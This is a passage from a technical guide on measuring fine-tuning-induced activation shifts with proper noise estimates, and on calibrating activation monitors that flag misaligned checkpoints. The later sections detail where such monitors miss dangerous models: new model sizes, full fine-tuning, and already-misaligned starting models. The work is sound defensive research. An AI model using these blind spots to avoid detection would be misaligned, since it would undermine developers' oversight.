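With one clean test, the limit $q$ is 95%, so the true rate could be almost anything. Ten clean tests would lower $q$ to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

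Identical copies are also the easiest possible null, because they produce the same activations on the same text. Two reruns of a harmless fine-tune with different seeds produce different activations, and a method this sensitive to small differences might well report that seed noise as a finding. The test is useful for showing that the crosscoder doesn't report a difference between identical models, but an auditor will never need to compare such models.

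Kassem and colleagues also report "0% method-level false positives" across ten fine-tuned models. But they counted a false positive whenever a method failed to find a feature that controlled the trained behaviour, which is actually a false negative. All ten models had been fine-tuned to behave differently, so the test could not measure how often a method flags a harmless model.

False positives did occur within models. The researchers tested the three highest-ranked features in each model, and in most settings only the first had a systematic effect. An analyst who reported all three without testing them would often include features that had no systematic effect.

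### A random dictionary detects the change too

Chen and colleagues tested whether they needed a trained dictionary to detect supervised fine-tuning. They replaced the encoder with 32,768 random directions and kept about 50 features active per text, as in the trained dictionary. They then rebuilt the co-activation graphs and compared the models again.

| Measurement | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
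|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between reinforcement learning runs | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Standard deviation of that overlap | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Overlap between base and supervised model | 0.937 | 0.840 |
| Supervised model, in standard deviations from the average | −15.9 | −16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning model, in standard deviations from the average | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The random dictionary separated the supervised model from the base just as clearly, although its features had no meaning. Any shift has some projection on most random directions, so thousands of random features will detect almost any large shift.

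The control used only one random dictionary, so it can't show how much the score would vary with another. The standard deviations came from reinforcement learning runs and from the older graphs built on several types of processor, which is why the −15.9 here differs from the earlier 17.8. The difference of 0.5 between the two dictionaries is not meaningful, but both results are far from zero.

A large score shows that the activations shifted, but it would have been about as large if the dictionary's features were meaningless. To name the feature that changed, the analyst also has to show that the same feature changes in dictionaries trained with other random seeds and that it affects the model's behavior.

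A feature can have a convincing label even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. The problem did show up in the seed test, where few of those features reappeared in other dictionaries.

Even a feature that affects the output may not explain what fine-tuning changed. Chen and colleagues disrupted the features that sent connections only in the supervised model's graph. This moved the model's output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random features of similar frequency, or 3.5 times as much by the median. But the earlier intervals from this test showed that, relative to features specific to the base model's graph, these features mattered less in the supervised model than in the base model.

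### The token at which a feature is tested

Researchers often test a feature's effect by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If feature $j$ has strength $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, they replace the activation $h$ with $h - z_j d_j$. A feature is active on many tokens, and researchers usually test it where it is strongest.

A feature's strongest token depends on the dictionary. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six dictionaries on each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same weights, so that a feature meant the same thing in each, but they differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. A feature had the same strongest token in two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time in one model and 11.3% in the other.

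The choice of token within a feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the measured effect, more than the feature, the dictionary and their interaction combined. The tokens came from different texts, so this figure includes the effect of context. Neither the token's position nor the feature's strength at that token explained much of the variation.

Testing every dictionary at the same tokens removed most of the apparent disagreement between them. The interaction between feature and dictionary fell from 7.6% of the variance to about zero in one model, and from 11.9% to 2.4% in a second model. Under another rule for choosing the shared tokens, the second model's figure was 6.3%, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the rule. Using more text made the disagreement worse, because there were more tokens on which the dictionaries could differ.

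An analyst can make the same mistake when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If they test a feature at the token where it activates most strongly in each model, a difference may come from the tokens instead of the training. They should therefore test both models at the same tokens, preferably several for each feature.

The analyst should also divide the effect of ablating a feature by the length of the vector removed. If fine-tuning doubles a feature's strength, ablation removes a vector twice as long, so the effect may grow even if later layers respond to the feature exactly as before. In one of Noël's comparisons, this correction reversed which group of features appeared to matter more.

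### A procedure for using dictionaries

1. **Use one fixed dictionary for both models.** Train it on the base model and check that it rebuilds both models' activations about equally well. A much larger error in the fine-tuned model may mean that fine-tuning added something that the dictionary can't represent.
2. **Test for a change before naming it.** Compare the shift with the rerun band, using the same dictionary for every rerun. Repeat the test with the raw activations, which need no dictionary.
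3. **Repeat the test with several random dictionaries.** If they detect the change just as well, the detection is no evidence for any particular feature.
4. **Train more dictionaries with different seeds.** For each feature to be named, report how many of them contain a match and in how many the match also changed.
5. **Run null pairs through the whole procedure.** Use pairs of reruns and pairs of matched benign controls, and include the step that picks the top features. Report the number of pairs along with the number of false alarms.
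6. **Ablate the named features** at the same tokens in both models, with random features of similar frequency and strength for comparison.

Five extra dictionaries are enough to expose many unstable features, since a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each would reappear in all five only 3% of the time. But the dictionaries have to start from different weights. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, had started from the same seed. Agreement among those dictionaries could therefore make features look more stable than they are.

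Extra dictionaries also can't replace reruns of the fine-tune, because they all read the same training run.

A crosscoder takes more compute to check than the fixed dictionary because it learns its features from the two models being compared, so each null pair needs a new crosscoder. Some of the difference between two crosscoders will also come from their own training. An analyst with limited compute can use the fixed dictionary to detect and measure the change, and use the crosscoder only to suggest features that the fixed dictionary might lack.

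## Calculating how large a shift must be

The threshold has to combine the noise between reading prompts, between reruns and between wordings, because a shift can clearly exceed the first and still be smaller than one of the others. The calculation works for the projection of a shift on a direction, but not for the shift's length, because noise inflates the length.

### Combining seed, wording and prompt noise

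Suppose an analyst measures the shift in $k$ reruns, using directions from $w$ independent wordings and $n$ independent reading prompts. The variance of the average shift is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{word}}^2}{w} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, $\sigma_{\text{word}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ are the standard deviations of the shift across reruns, wordings and prompts. The analyst computes them after subtracting the base model's readings, so the wording term includes only the part of a wording's effect that differs between the two models.

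The square root of this variance is the standard error. The minimum detectable shift is about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection in a two-sided test at the 5% level. In an invented example, the standard deviations are 1 for seed, 2 for wording and 6 for prompts.

| Reruns | Wordings | Prompts | Variance (seed + wording + prompts) | Standard error | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
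| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 + 4 + 0.36 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 + 4 + 0.036 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 1 + 0.44 + 0.36 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 0.25 + 0.44 + 0.36 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the minimum detectable shift, because most of the variance comes from the wording. Adding eight wordings reduces it from 6.5 to 3.8 without further training, so that is a better first step here than rerunning the training.

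An analyst who accounted only for variation between prompts would put the standard error of the first design at 6/√100 = 0.6, about a quarter of its true value. With 1,000 prompts, that estimate would fall to 0.19, but the true error would barely change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same problem in studies that use AI models as judges. Standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53–70% too small, and adding data made the confidence intervals less trustworthy.

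Kaplan also found that activation readings varied more with the fine-tuning seed than with the sample of prompts. On some traits, two fine-tunes with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while resampling the prompts changed the readings by only 1–3%.

The largest source of noise varies between settings. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Analysts should therefore estimate the standard deviations in a small pilot study. The pilot needs more than one run and more than one wording, because a standard deviation can't be estimated from a single value.

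### The missing interactions

The short formula leaves out interactions, such as a wording that gives a large shift in one rerun but not in another. With all of them included, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_{s}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{w}^2}{w} + \frac{\sigma_{p}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{sw}^2}{kw} + \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{kn} + \frac{\sigma_{wp}^2}{wn} + \frac{\sigma_{e}^2}{kwn},$$

where $s$, $w$ and $p$ stand for seed, wording and prompt, and $e$ for whatever remains. If the seed-by-wording interaction has a standard deviation of 1.5, it raises the minimum detectable shift from 6.5 to 7.7 with one run and one wording. With four runs and nine wordings, it raises it only from 2.9 to 3.0, because the formula divides that interaction's variance by 36.

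If every rerun uses the same wordings and prompts, the observed spread between reruns already includes the seed's interactions with both, so adding separate terms for those interactions would count them twice.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used this kind of formula to plan comparisons between game-playing agents with and without memory. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred, because 76% of the verdict's variance came from evaluation noise. Averaging the size of the shift across reruns likewise uses more of the data than counting the reruns that passed a threshold.

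### The threshold and the minimum detectable shift

*Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect with a given chance of producing a significant result. To be significant, the measured shift must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of significance, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero, so that noise pulls the measurement below the threshold only 20% of the time.

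With four reruns, nine wordings and 100 prompts, the significance threshold is 1.96 × 1.03 = 2.0, and the minimum detectable shift is 2.9. This design would miss a true shift of 2.0 half the time. A measured shift of 2.5 is significant even though it is below 2.9. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* suggests reporting the minimum detectable effect alongside the estimate and its standard error or confidence interval.

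Auditors can lower the multiplier to 2.49 by using a one-sided test, which Bloom recommends when only one direction matters for the decision. This suits a search for a shift towards power-seeking if the auditor chose that direction beforehand, but the test would not detect a shift the other way. If missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, the auditor may want more than 80% power. Kaplan gives factors of 1.16 for 90% power and 1.29 for 95%, which would raise a multiplier of 2.9 to 3.3 or 3.7.

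Halving the minimum detectable shift takes about four times as much data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points on a benchmark, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

To plan a study for a shift of size $\delta$, the analyst can solve the formula for the number of reruns:

$$k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{(\delta/2.8)^2 - \sigma_{\text{word}}^2/w - \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2/n}.$$

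In the invented example, detecting a shift of 3 with nine wordings and 100 prompts takes three reruns. For a shift of 2, the denominator is negative, so no number of reruns is enough. With 20 wordings and 200 prompts, eight reruns would be enough to detect a shift of 2.

### A recipe's average effect and one unusual model

The amount of seed noise to include depends on the question. The table uses nine wordings and 100 prompts throughout. For comparisons between fine-tunes, the wording and prompt noise is the noise in the difference between them. The example keeps this noise the same size for simplicity.

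| Question | Seed variance | Standard error | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did this checkpoint move from its base? | None | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| How far does this recipe move a model on average? (4 reruns) | 1/4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Does this recipe move models further than a benign one? (4 reruns of each) | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Is this one model unusual among benign fine-tunes? (4 reference reruns) | 1 + 1/4 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

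The last question is the usual one in monitoring, where an auditor receives a single finished model. More reruns of its recipe would describe the recipe better, but they wouldn't average away the chance variation in this particular model. Its seed variance therefore stays at 1, and the average of the four reference runs adds another quarter:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{\text{word}}^2}{w} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}.$$

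Even with unlimited reference runs, the minimum detectable shift would fall only from 4.0 to 3.8. With unlimited wordings and prompts as well, it would still be 2.8.

A fine-tuning recipe can have a clear average effect even when many of the models it produces don't look unusual individually. Suppose benign fine-tunes shift activations by 4 on average and harmful ones by 6, with a standard deviation of 1 across seeds and no other noise. With ten runs of each, the two averages would differ by about 4.5 standard errors. But a typical harmful model is only two standard deviations above the benign average, so an auditor who flags individual models above that level would miss about half of the harmful ones.

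Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, explain that a larger control group gives a better estimate of the normal range but doesn't narrow it. In their example, a patient scores two standard deviations below the healthy average. With 16 controls, a one-sided test has a 58% chance of detecting the difference. An unlimited number of controls would raise that chance only to 64%.

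### When the spread comes from a few reruns

The 2.8 multiplier assumes that the analyst knows the standard deviations. Four reruns give a poor estimate of the seed standard deviation. If the noise is normal, the estimate is too low about 61% of the time. Dividing by an estimate that is too low makes the suspect model look more unusual than it is.

For a single case compared with $k$ reference runs, Rittmo and McIntosh describe a corrected test:

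$$t = \frac{s_{\text{suspect}} - \bar s_{\text{ref}}}{\hat\sigma_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}.$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ are the average and standard deviation of the reference shifts. The analyst compares $t$ with a $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Suppose four reference runs have an average shift of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the suspect's shift is 7. The suspect is three standard deviations above the average, which would give $p = 0.003$ if the standard deviation were known exactly. With the correction, $t = 3/\sqrt{1.25} = 2.7$, and with 3 degrees of freedom $p = 0.075$.

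The next table applies this test with seed noise alone. Distances are in standard deviations between reruns.

| Reference runs | Distance the suspect must exceed | True difference with 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Going from three reference runs to five helps far more than going from ten to twenty. The correction is smaller when much of the noise comes from wordings and prompts, because there are more of them than reference runs. In the monitoring example, estimating all three standard deviations from the four reference runs, nine wordings and 100 prompts raises the minimum detectable shift from 4.0 to about 4.6. This calculation uses Satterthwaite's approximation for combined variances.

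Analysts can also pool reruns from several recipes to estimate noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports a noise estimate from five runs of one small language model configuration and two runs of each of 15 others. The five runs provide four degrees of freedom and each pair provides one, for a total of 19. With 19 degrees of freedom, the threshold for a suspect with four reference runs would fall from 3.6 to 2.3 standard deviations. Pooling assumes that every recipe is equally noisy, but the earlier rerun bands for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by a factor of about three, so pooling is safest among recipes that differ only in their data.

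All these multipliers assume roughly normal noise, so ranks are safer if some reruns might collapse, or if the measure is a length or a graph distance. Because of the earlier rank bound of $1/(k+1)$, ranks alone need at least 19 reference runs to reach 0.05. With four runs, the analyst should report both the rank and the $t$ result, and say that the $t$ result depends on normal noise.

### Checking the calculation on known cases

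An analyst can test the threshold on comparisons with known answers before using it on a suspect model. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a check with null pairs, two runs of the same AI agent with different seeds. When one seed controlled all the cases in a run, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what a formula for independent cases predicted, so the true standard error was about 30% larger than the formula's. When each case had its own random key, the variance was 0.9 times the prediction.

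The same study also planted effects to measure how often a test would detect them. For one agent, a test using twelve runs split into two groups detected a planted two-percentage-point effect 74.5% of the time. A test with only one run per group detected it 12.8% of the time.

For activation shifts, the null pairs can be reruns of a benign fine-tuning recipe. If their shifts differ more than the formula predicts, the formula omits some source of noise. The planted effect can come from fine-tuning on data with a small, known share of harmful examples. Adding a fixed vector to the activations would be a weaker test, because that shift wouldn't vary between prompts as a real one does.

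### Testing many layers, traits and checkpoints

Testing seven traits at three layers and ten checkpoints takes 210 tests. At the 5% level, about ten would be significant even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.7 standard errors if the analyst knows the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is estimated from four reference runs, the threshold rises from 3.2 to about 21 standard errors, so a small study can't support that many separate tests.

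With rank tests, it takes even fewer comparisons to make significance impossible. With four runs of each of two recipes, correcting for two tests raises the lowest possible $p$-value from 0.029 to 0.057, so neither test could be significant at the 0.05 level.

There are several ways to lose less power:

- **Test fewer things.** Choose one layer and one or two traits for the main test, and label everything else exploratory.
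- **Use Holm's correction.** Compare the smallest of $m$ $p$-values with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Reveron-Fonseca used it for three main comparisons, and still counted one that was planned but never run.
- **Limit the share of false discoveries.** The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below a chosen level. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (2025) applies it to separate tests for each language within a model family. It suits a search for leads better than a verdict on one model.
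- **Compare the largest results.** The earlier comparison of each model's largest shift across layers also works across traits and checkpoints. It allows for correlation between the tests, which Bonferroni's correction ignores.

Reporting the best layer as a finding is risky even after a correction. Several layers had nearly the same score, so when Noël resampled the test items, the location of the highest-scoring layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and up to 83%.

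Checkpoints from one training run also share its seed, so an unusual run can exceed the threshold at ten checkpoints in a row without providing ten independent pieces of evidence. Requiring several consecutive checkpoints to exceed the threshold filters out brief fluctuations, but not the effect of a seed that shifts activations throughout the run.

### Multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis deals with choices that aren't random samples, such as layers, token positions and extraction methods, by running every defensible combination and showing all the results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

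1. List the decisions that the researchers could have made differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each decision.
3. Combine them and remove implausible or invalid combinations.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.

They applied this to a published study of news coverage of China, using 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, as in the original, but some intervals included zero.

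Measuring the activation shift with a second set of reading prompts doubles the earlier twelve procedures (three layers, two token positions and two extraction methods) to 24. This needs no extra training, but all the results come from the same fine-tuned models, so agreement among them isn't evidence that other seeds would give similar results.

Researchers often plot the estimates from smallest to largest in a specification curve. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) includes a grid under each curve that shows which option each estimate used, but only for the three choices that most often overturned the published result. A reader can see from such a grid whether all the low shifts came from, say, one layer.

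The main criticism is that including indefensible combinations distorts the summary. Suppose eight of the 24 combinations use a layer where the direction can't separate the prompts used to define it. If those eight show no shift and the other 16 all show a clear one, reporting "16 of 24 significant" makes a solid result look fragile. Adding near-copies of a favourable procedure would make the result look stronger than it is.

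Researchers disagree about how strictly to filter specifications. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, describes a dispute over a political science study with billions of them. Auspurg proposed rules for deciding which specifications are justified, and in one application only 1,152 of 92,160 passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran the original study, replied that researchers also disagree about what counts as justified. Okubo thinks both sides have a point, and suggests grouping the specifications by the assumption that justifies them before summarising the results.

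With $p_g$ the share of combinations in group $g$, $m_g$ and $V_g$ their average and variance, and $m$ the overall average, the total variance splits exactly:

$$V = \sum_g p_g V_g + \sum_g p_g (m_g - m)^2.$$

Suppose three procedures at layer 16 give shifts of 4, 5 and 6, and three at layer 28 give 0, 1 and 2. The variance within each layer is 0.67 and the variance between the layers is 4, so 86% of the total variance comes from the choice of layer. The overall average of 3 describes neither layer, so it is more useful to conclude that the shift appears at layer 16 and is small or absent at layer 28.

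Grouping estimates can also show consistent support for a result that looks weak when they are pooled. In Okubo's analysis of the union wage premium, a fifth of the pooled estimates were negative. But six of the seven sets of causal assumptions allowed an estimate, and all six gave a positive, significant premium.

For activation shifts, the filter should use only the base model and benign fine-tunes, so that the suspect's result can't influence it. Researchers can sensibly remove a combination if, for example, its token position lands on padding or its direction fails on held-out defining prompts. Linde and colleagues recommend registering a small multiverse of the most important choices in advance, because selecting them afterwards gives researchers another way to influence the result. They also recommend reporting combinations that failed to run.

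### Claiming that nothing changed

A non-significant shift isn't evidence of no change, because the design may have been too noisy to detect a change. To support a claim of no change, the analyst needs an equivalence bound, which gives the largest shift that could still be present.

Kaplan takes the 90% confidence interval for the change and reports the smallest range around zero that contains it. The interval is 90% because the claim combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease.

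When Kaplan compared fine-tuned models' answers, a Qwen model tested with its reasoning on had an interval of −2.9 to +0.9 percentage points, so its bound was 2.9. A Llama model had an interval of −8.6 to +4.2, so its bound was 8.6. Neither change was significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a change of 5 points. That result applies only to the configuration tested, since the same Qwen model changed by 30 points with its reasoning off.

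Kaplan used 5 points as a rough standard when planning the experiments, but didn't fix it as the bound before measuring. A bound chosen afterwards is less convincing, because the researcher can always pick one just wide enough to include the result. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan set the bound before the run, at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale of answer quality.

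For activations, the limit could come from a fine-tune that is known to be harmful. Suppose the mildest such fine-tune shifts the projection by 6 more than its benign control, and the auditor decides in advance that half of this, 3, is the smallest difference that matters. If the suspect recipe's measured difference is 0.4, the conclusion depends on the standard error:

| Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalence bound | Rules out a difference of 3? |
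|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | −3.4 to 4.2 | 4.2 | No |
| 1.0 | −1.2 to 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |

Showing that there is no important shift takes about as much data as detecting one. If the true difference is zero, an analyst needs a standard error of about 3/2.9 = 1.0 for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 3 in either direction. Detecting a difference of 3 with the same probability requires a standard error of 3/2.8 = 1.1.

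The interval has to include noise from seeds and wording as well as prompts, or an auditor could declare a recipe harmless because one seed happened to produce a small shift.

### A decision procedure

1. **State the question.** Decide whether it concerns one checkpoint, a recipe's average effect or one possibly unusual model, and choose the matching baseline. A claim about harmful data needs a benign control.
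2. **Fix the measurement.** Choose the layer, token position, extraction method, main trait and smallest shift that matters.
3. **Run a pilot.** Estimate the seed, wording and prompt noise from benign fine-tunes, with at least four reruns if possible.
4. **Calculate the minimum detectable shift.** If it is larger than the smallest shift that matters, reduce the largest term in the variance, starting with whatever is cheapest.
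5. **Check the threshold** on null pairs and on a fine-tune with a known effect.
6. **Measure the suspect** and calculate the 95% and 90% intervals for its difference from the baseline, using the $t$ distribution if the spread comes from a few runs and correcting for multiple tests.
7. **Compare both intervals with the limits** in the table below.
8. **Run the small multiverse** and report any choice that changes the conclusion.

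| 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes zero | Extends beyond the smallest shift that matters | There is a shift, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Excludes zero | Stays within it | There is a shift, but it is too small to matter |
| Includes zero | Stays within it | Any shift is too small to matter |
| Includes zero | Extends beyond it | The test is inconclusive |

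An inconclusive result calls for more data or a better design, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a pass.

### A reporting checklist

- The question, the baseline and the smallest shift that matters, with the date on which the analyst fixed them
- The number of reruns of the suspect recipe and the control, and what the seed changed in each
- The layer, exact token position, extraction formula, type of processor and code version
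- Every defining prompt and reading prompt, with paraphrases grouped together
- The shift for each rerun and each wording, as well as the average
- The seed, wording and prompt standard deviations, how many observations each came from, and any interactions left out
- The standard error, the confidence interval and the minimum detectable shift
- The score of a label-shuffled direction under the same procedure
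- The number of layers, traits and checkpoints tested, and the correction used
- The results of the null pairs and the known-effect test
- All the multiverse results, including failed combinations and the reasons for removing any
- An equivalence bound for every claim of no change

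## From a detected shift to a warning of misalignment

A shift can exceed every source of measurement noise and still be harmless. Chen and colleagues' function-calling fine-tune clearly shifted the model's co-activation graph, although the training data were harmless and the gain in accuracy on 100 test items wasn't distinguishable from zero. The accuracy and graph results are only loosely comparable, because the accuracy test used function-calling tasks and the graphs used general text.

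An activation shift above a threshold set by noise shows only that fine-tuning changed the model. To set a threshold that warns of misalignment, an analyst has to measure both the shift and the behaviour of many fine-tuned models, then work out which shifts go with misaligned answers.

### Calibrating a monitor on behaviour

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for each of their four main models. The method has five steps:

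1. Fine-tune the model on four calibration datasets with three seeds each. The datasets contain insecure code, bad medical advice, compliance with harmful requests, and maths problems.
2. At 13 checkpoints in each run, measure the average shift on 115 reading prompts and project it on seven trait directions.
3. At the same checkpoints, ask the model 72 open-ended questions and record the share of misaligned answers.
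4. Train a predictor to estimate that share from the seven projections.
5. Raise an alarm at any new checkpoint where the predicted share exceeds 6%.

The traits are honesty, sycophancy, harmlessness, power-seeking, helpfulness, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The monitor divides each projection by the length of the base model's average activation.

The main predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might predict that 20% of answers will be misaligned if honesty has fallen by more than 0.1 and harmlessness by more than 0.2, and 2% otherwise. Two shifts of equal length can therefore lead to very different predictions.

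The behavioural labels are noisy near the threshold. If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint is labelled dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A model with a true misalignment rate of 8% would give four or fewer misaligned answers, and so be labelled safe, in about 31% of tests. Even a perfect monitor's results would therefore sometimes differ from the label.

### Results on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitors on three datasets they hadn't used for calibration: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences. Four models and three seeds gave 36 runs with 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The monitors missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares these monitors with simpler ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

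| What the monitor uses | Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait projections | Random forest | 1.8% (0.4–3.6) | 2.0% (0.4–4.4) |
| Seven trait projections | Linear | 16.6% (5.8–29.6) | 21.1% (7.7–39.1) |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | Linear | 3.7% (0.0–9.9) | 25.5% (11.8–42.0) |
| Distance along the main axis of change | Random forest | 18.9% (7.8–32.1) | 4.8% (1.6–9.2) |
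| Length of the raw shift | Random forest | 24.0% (12.2–38.9) | 2.0% (0.4–4.6) |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% (31.7–65.8) | 15.9% (12.1–20.1) |

The intervals come from resampling whole runs, because checkpoints from one run aren't independent. They don't show how much the rates would vary with other datasets.

The length of the raw shift did especially badly on Llama checkpoints trained on subtle misinformation, which accounted for 27 of its 52 misses. A length threshold that seems adequate on average can therefore fail for a particular kind of harmful data.

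The predictor matters almost as much as the measurements. A third type, boosted trees, missed only 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but had a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. In tests that used only the calibration data, all three predictors had a balanced accuracy of 71–72%, and the boosted trees ranked checkpoints better than the random forest did. A developer relying on those tests could easily have chosen the boosted trees, with their higher false-alarm rate.

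Traits that do well in calibration can also fail on new data. A set of three traits (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness) had the best worst-case ranking in the calibration tests but missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint in the new data. The honesty trait by itself missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints across the four models.

The new datasets were also easier than they might seem, because financial advice and misinformation resemble the bad medical advice used for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated the monitors without any harmful-advice data, but with the extreme-sports data added, they missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints and gave 5.3% false alarms.

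All 12 runs that stayed safe were fine-tuned on number sequences, which barely shifted the activations. The matched extreme-sports control was a harder test of false alarms because its benign runs shifted the activations much further, and the false-alarm rate there was still only 0.9%.

### Alarms usually come when behaviour changes

The monitor rarely gives advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the behavioural test crossed 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 runs and after it in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. Llama trained on risky financial advice had the longest average lead, at ten steps, or one checkpoint.

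The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less computation than the behavioural test. A reading takes one pass through 115 prompts and generates no text, while the behavioural test generates 72 answers and uses another model to grade each one twice. Developers could check every checkpoint with the monitor and run the behavioural test only after an alarm, but they would still have to run many behavioural tests during calibration.

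### Where the calibration fails

A monitor that works well in one setting can miss almost everything in another. In the table, the adjusted results for full fine-tuning come from lowering the threshold, and those in the other rows come from new or additional calibration data.

| New setting | Missed / false alarms, old monitor | Missed / false alarms, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, instead of LoRA | 21.7% / 0% | 8.9% / 2.6% |
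| Qwen with 14 billion parameters | 100% / 0% | 16.4% / 0% |
| Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters | 0% / 7.4% | 0% / 5.9% |
| Too few dangerous calibration examples | 68.0% / 0% | 7.6% / 5.3% |

Full fine-tuning shifts the activations much faster than LoRA. The distance along the main axis levelled off within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its predictions were too low for the 6% threshold. Nghiem and colleagues chose a new threshold using the test labels, so the adjusted result is optimistic.

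A random forest can't predict a misalignment rate above the highest one in its calibration data, because each tree predicts an average of rates from those data. Without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets, the Qwen and Gemma calibration runs contained no dangerous checkpoints, so their monitors could never predict more than 6%, whatever the activations were, and missed every dangerous checkpoint. Mistral still had 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints from other datasets, and its monitor missed only 1.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

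A linear predictor can extrapolate beyond its calibration data. Without recalibration, it missed 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints on the larger Qwen model, while the random forest missed all of them. The most accurate predictor in a familiar setting may therefore be a poor choice for a new model.

If a model is already misaligned before the new fine-tuning, subtracting its starting activations hides that misalignment. The monitor never raised an alarm on runs that started from such models, even with thresholds as low as 5%. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint at thresholds from 5% to 15%. Raising the threshold to 22%, for both the alarm and the definition of danger, gave 21% misses and 10% false alarms, but the uncertainty intervals were very wide because there were only nine runs. A definition that calls a model with 20% misaligned answers safe also isn't much use.

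Recalibration helps more with long training runs. Nghiem and colleagues took a simpler alarm, which estimates the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous, and added the number of training steps and a long harmless run to its calibration. At a cutoff of 50%, this alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in runs on 5,000 examples, with a false alarm rate of at most 2.8% in any model. But the results were sensitive to the cutoff. At 40%, the alarm wrongly flagged 25% of the safe Qwen checkpoints, and at 60% it missed 26% of the dangerous Llama ones.

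### When dangerous models are rare

In the main test, 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct, but 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. Dangerous models are probably much rarer among ordinary fine-tunes, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false.

Suppose 1% of fine-tunes are dangerous, and the checkpoint error rates apply to whole runs. Among 10,000 fine-tunes, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 198. Only 98 of the 296 alarms, or about a third, are true.

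In general, with a share $\pi$ of dangerous models, a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The table applies the formula to four of the monitors.

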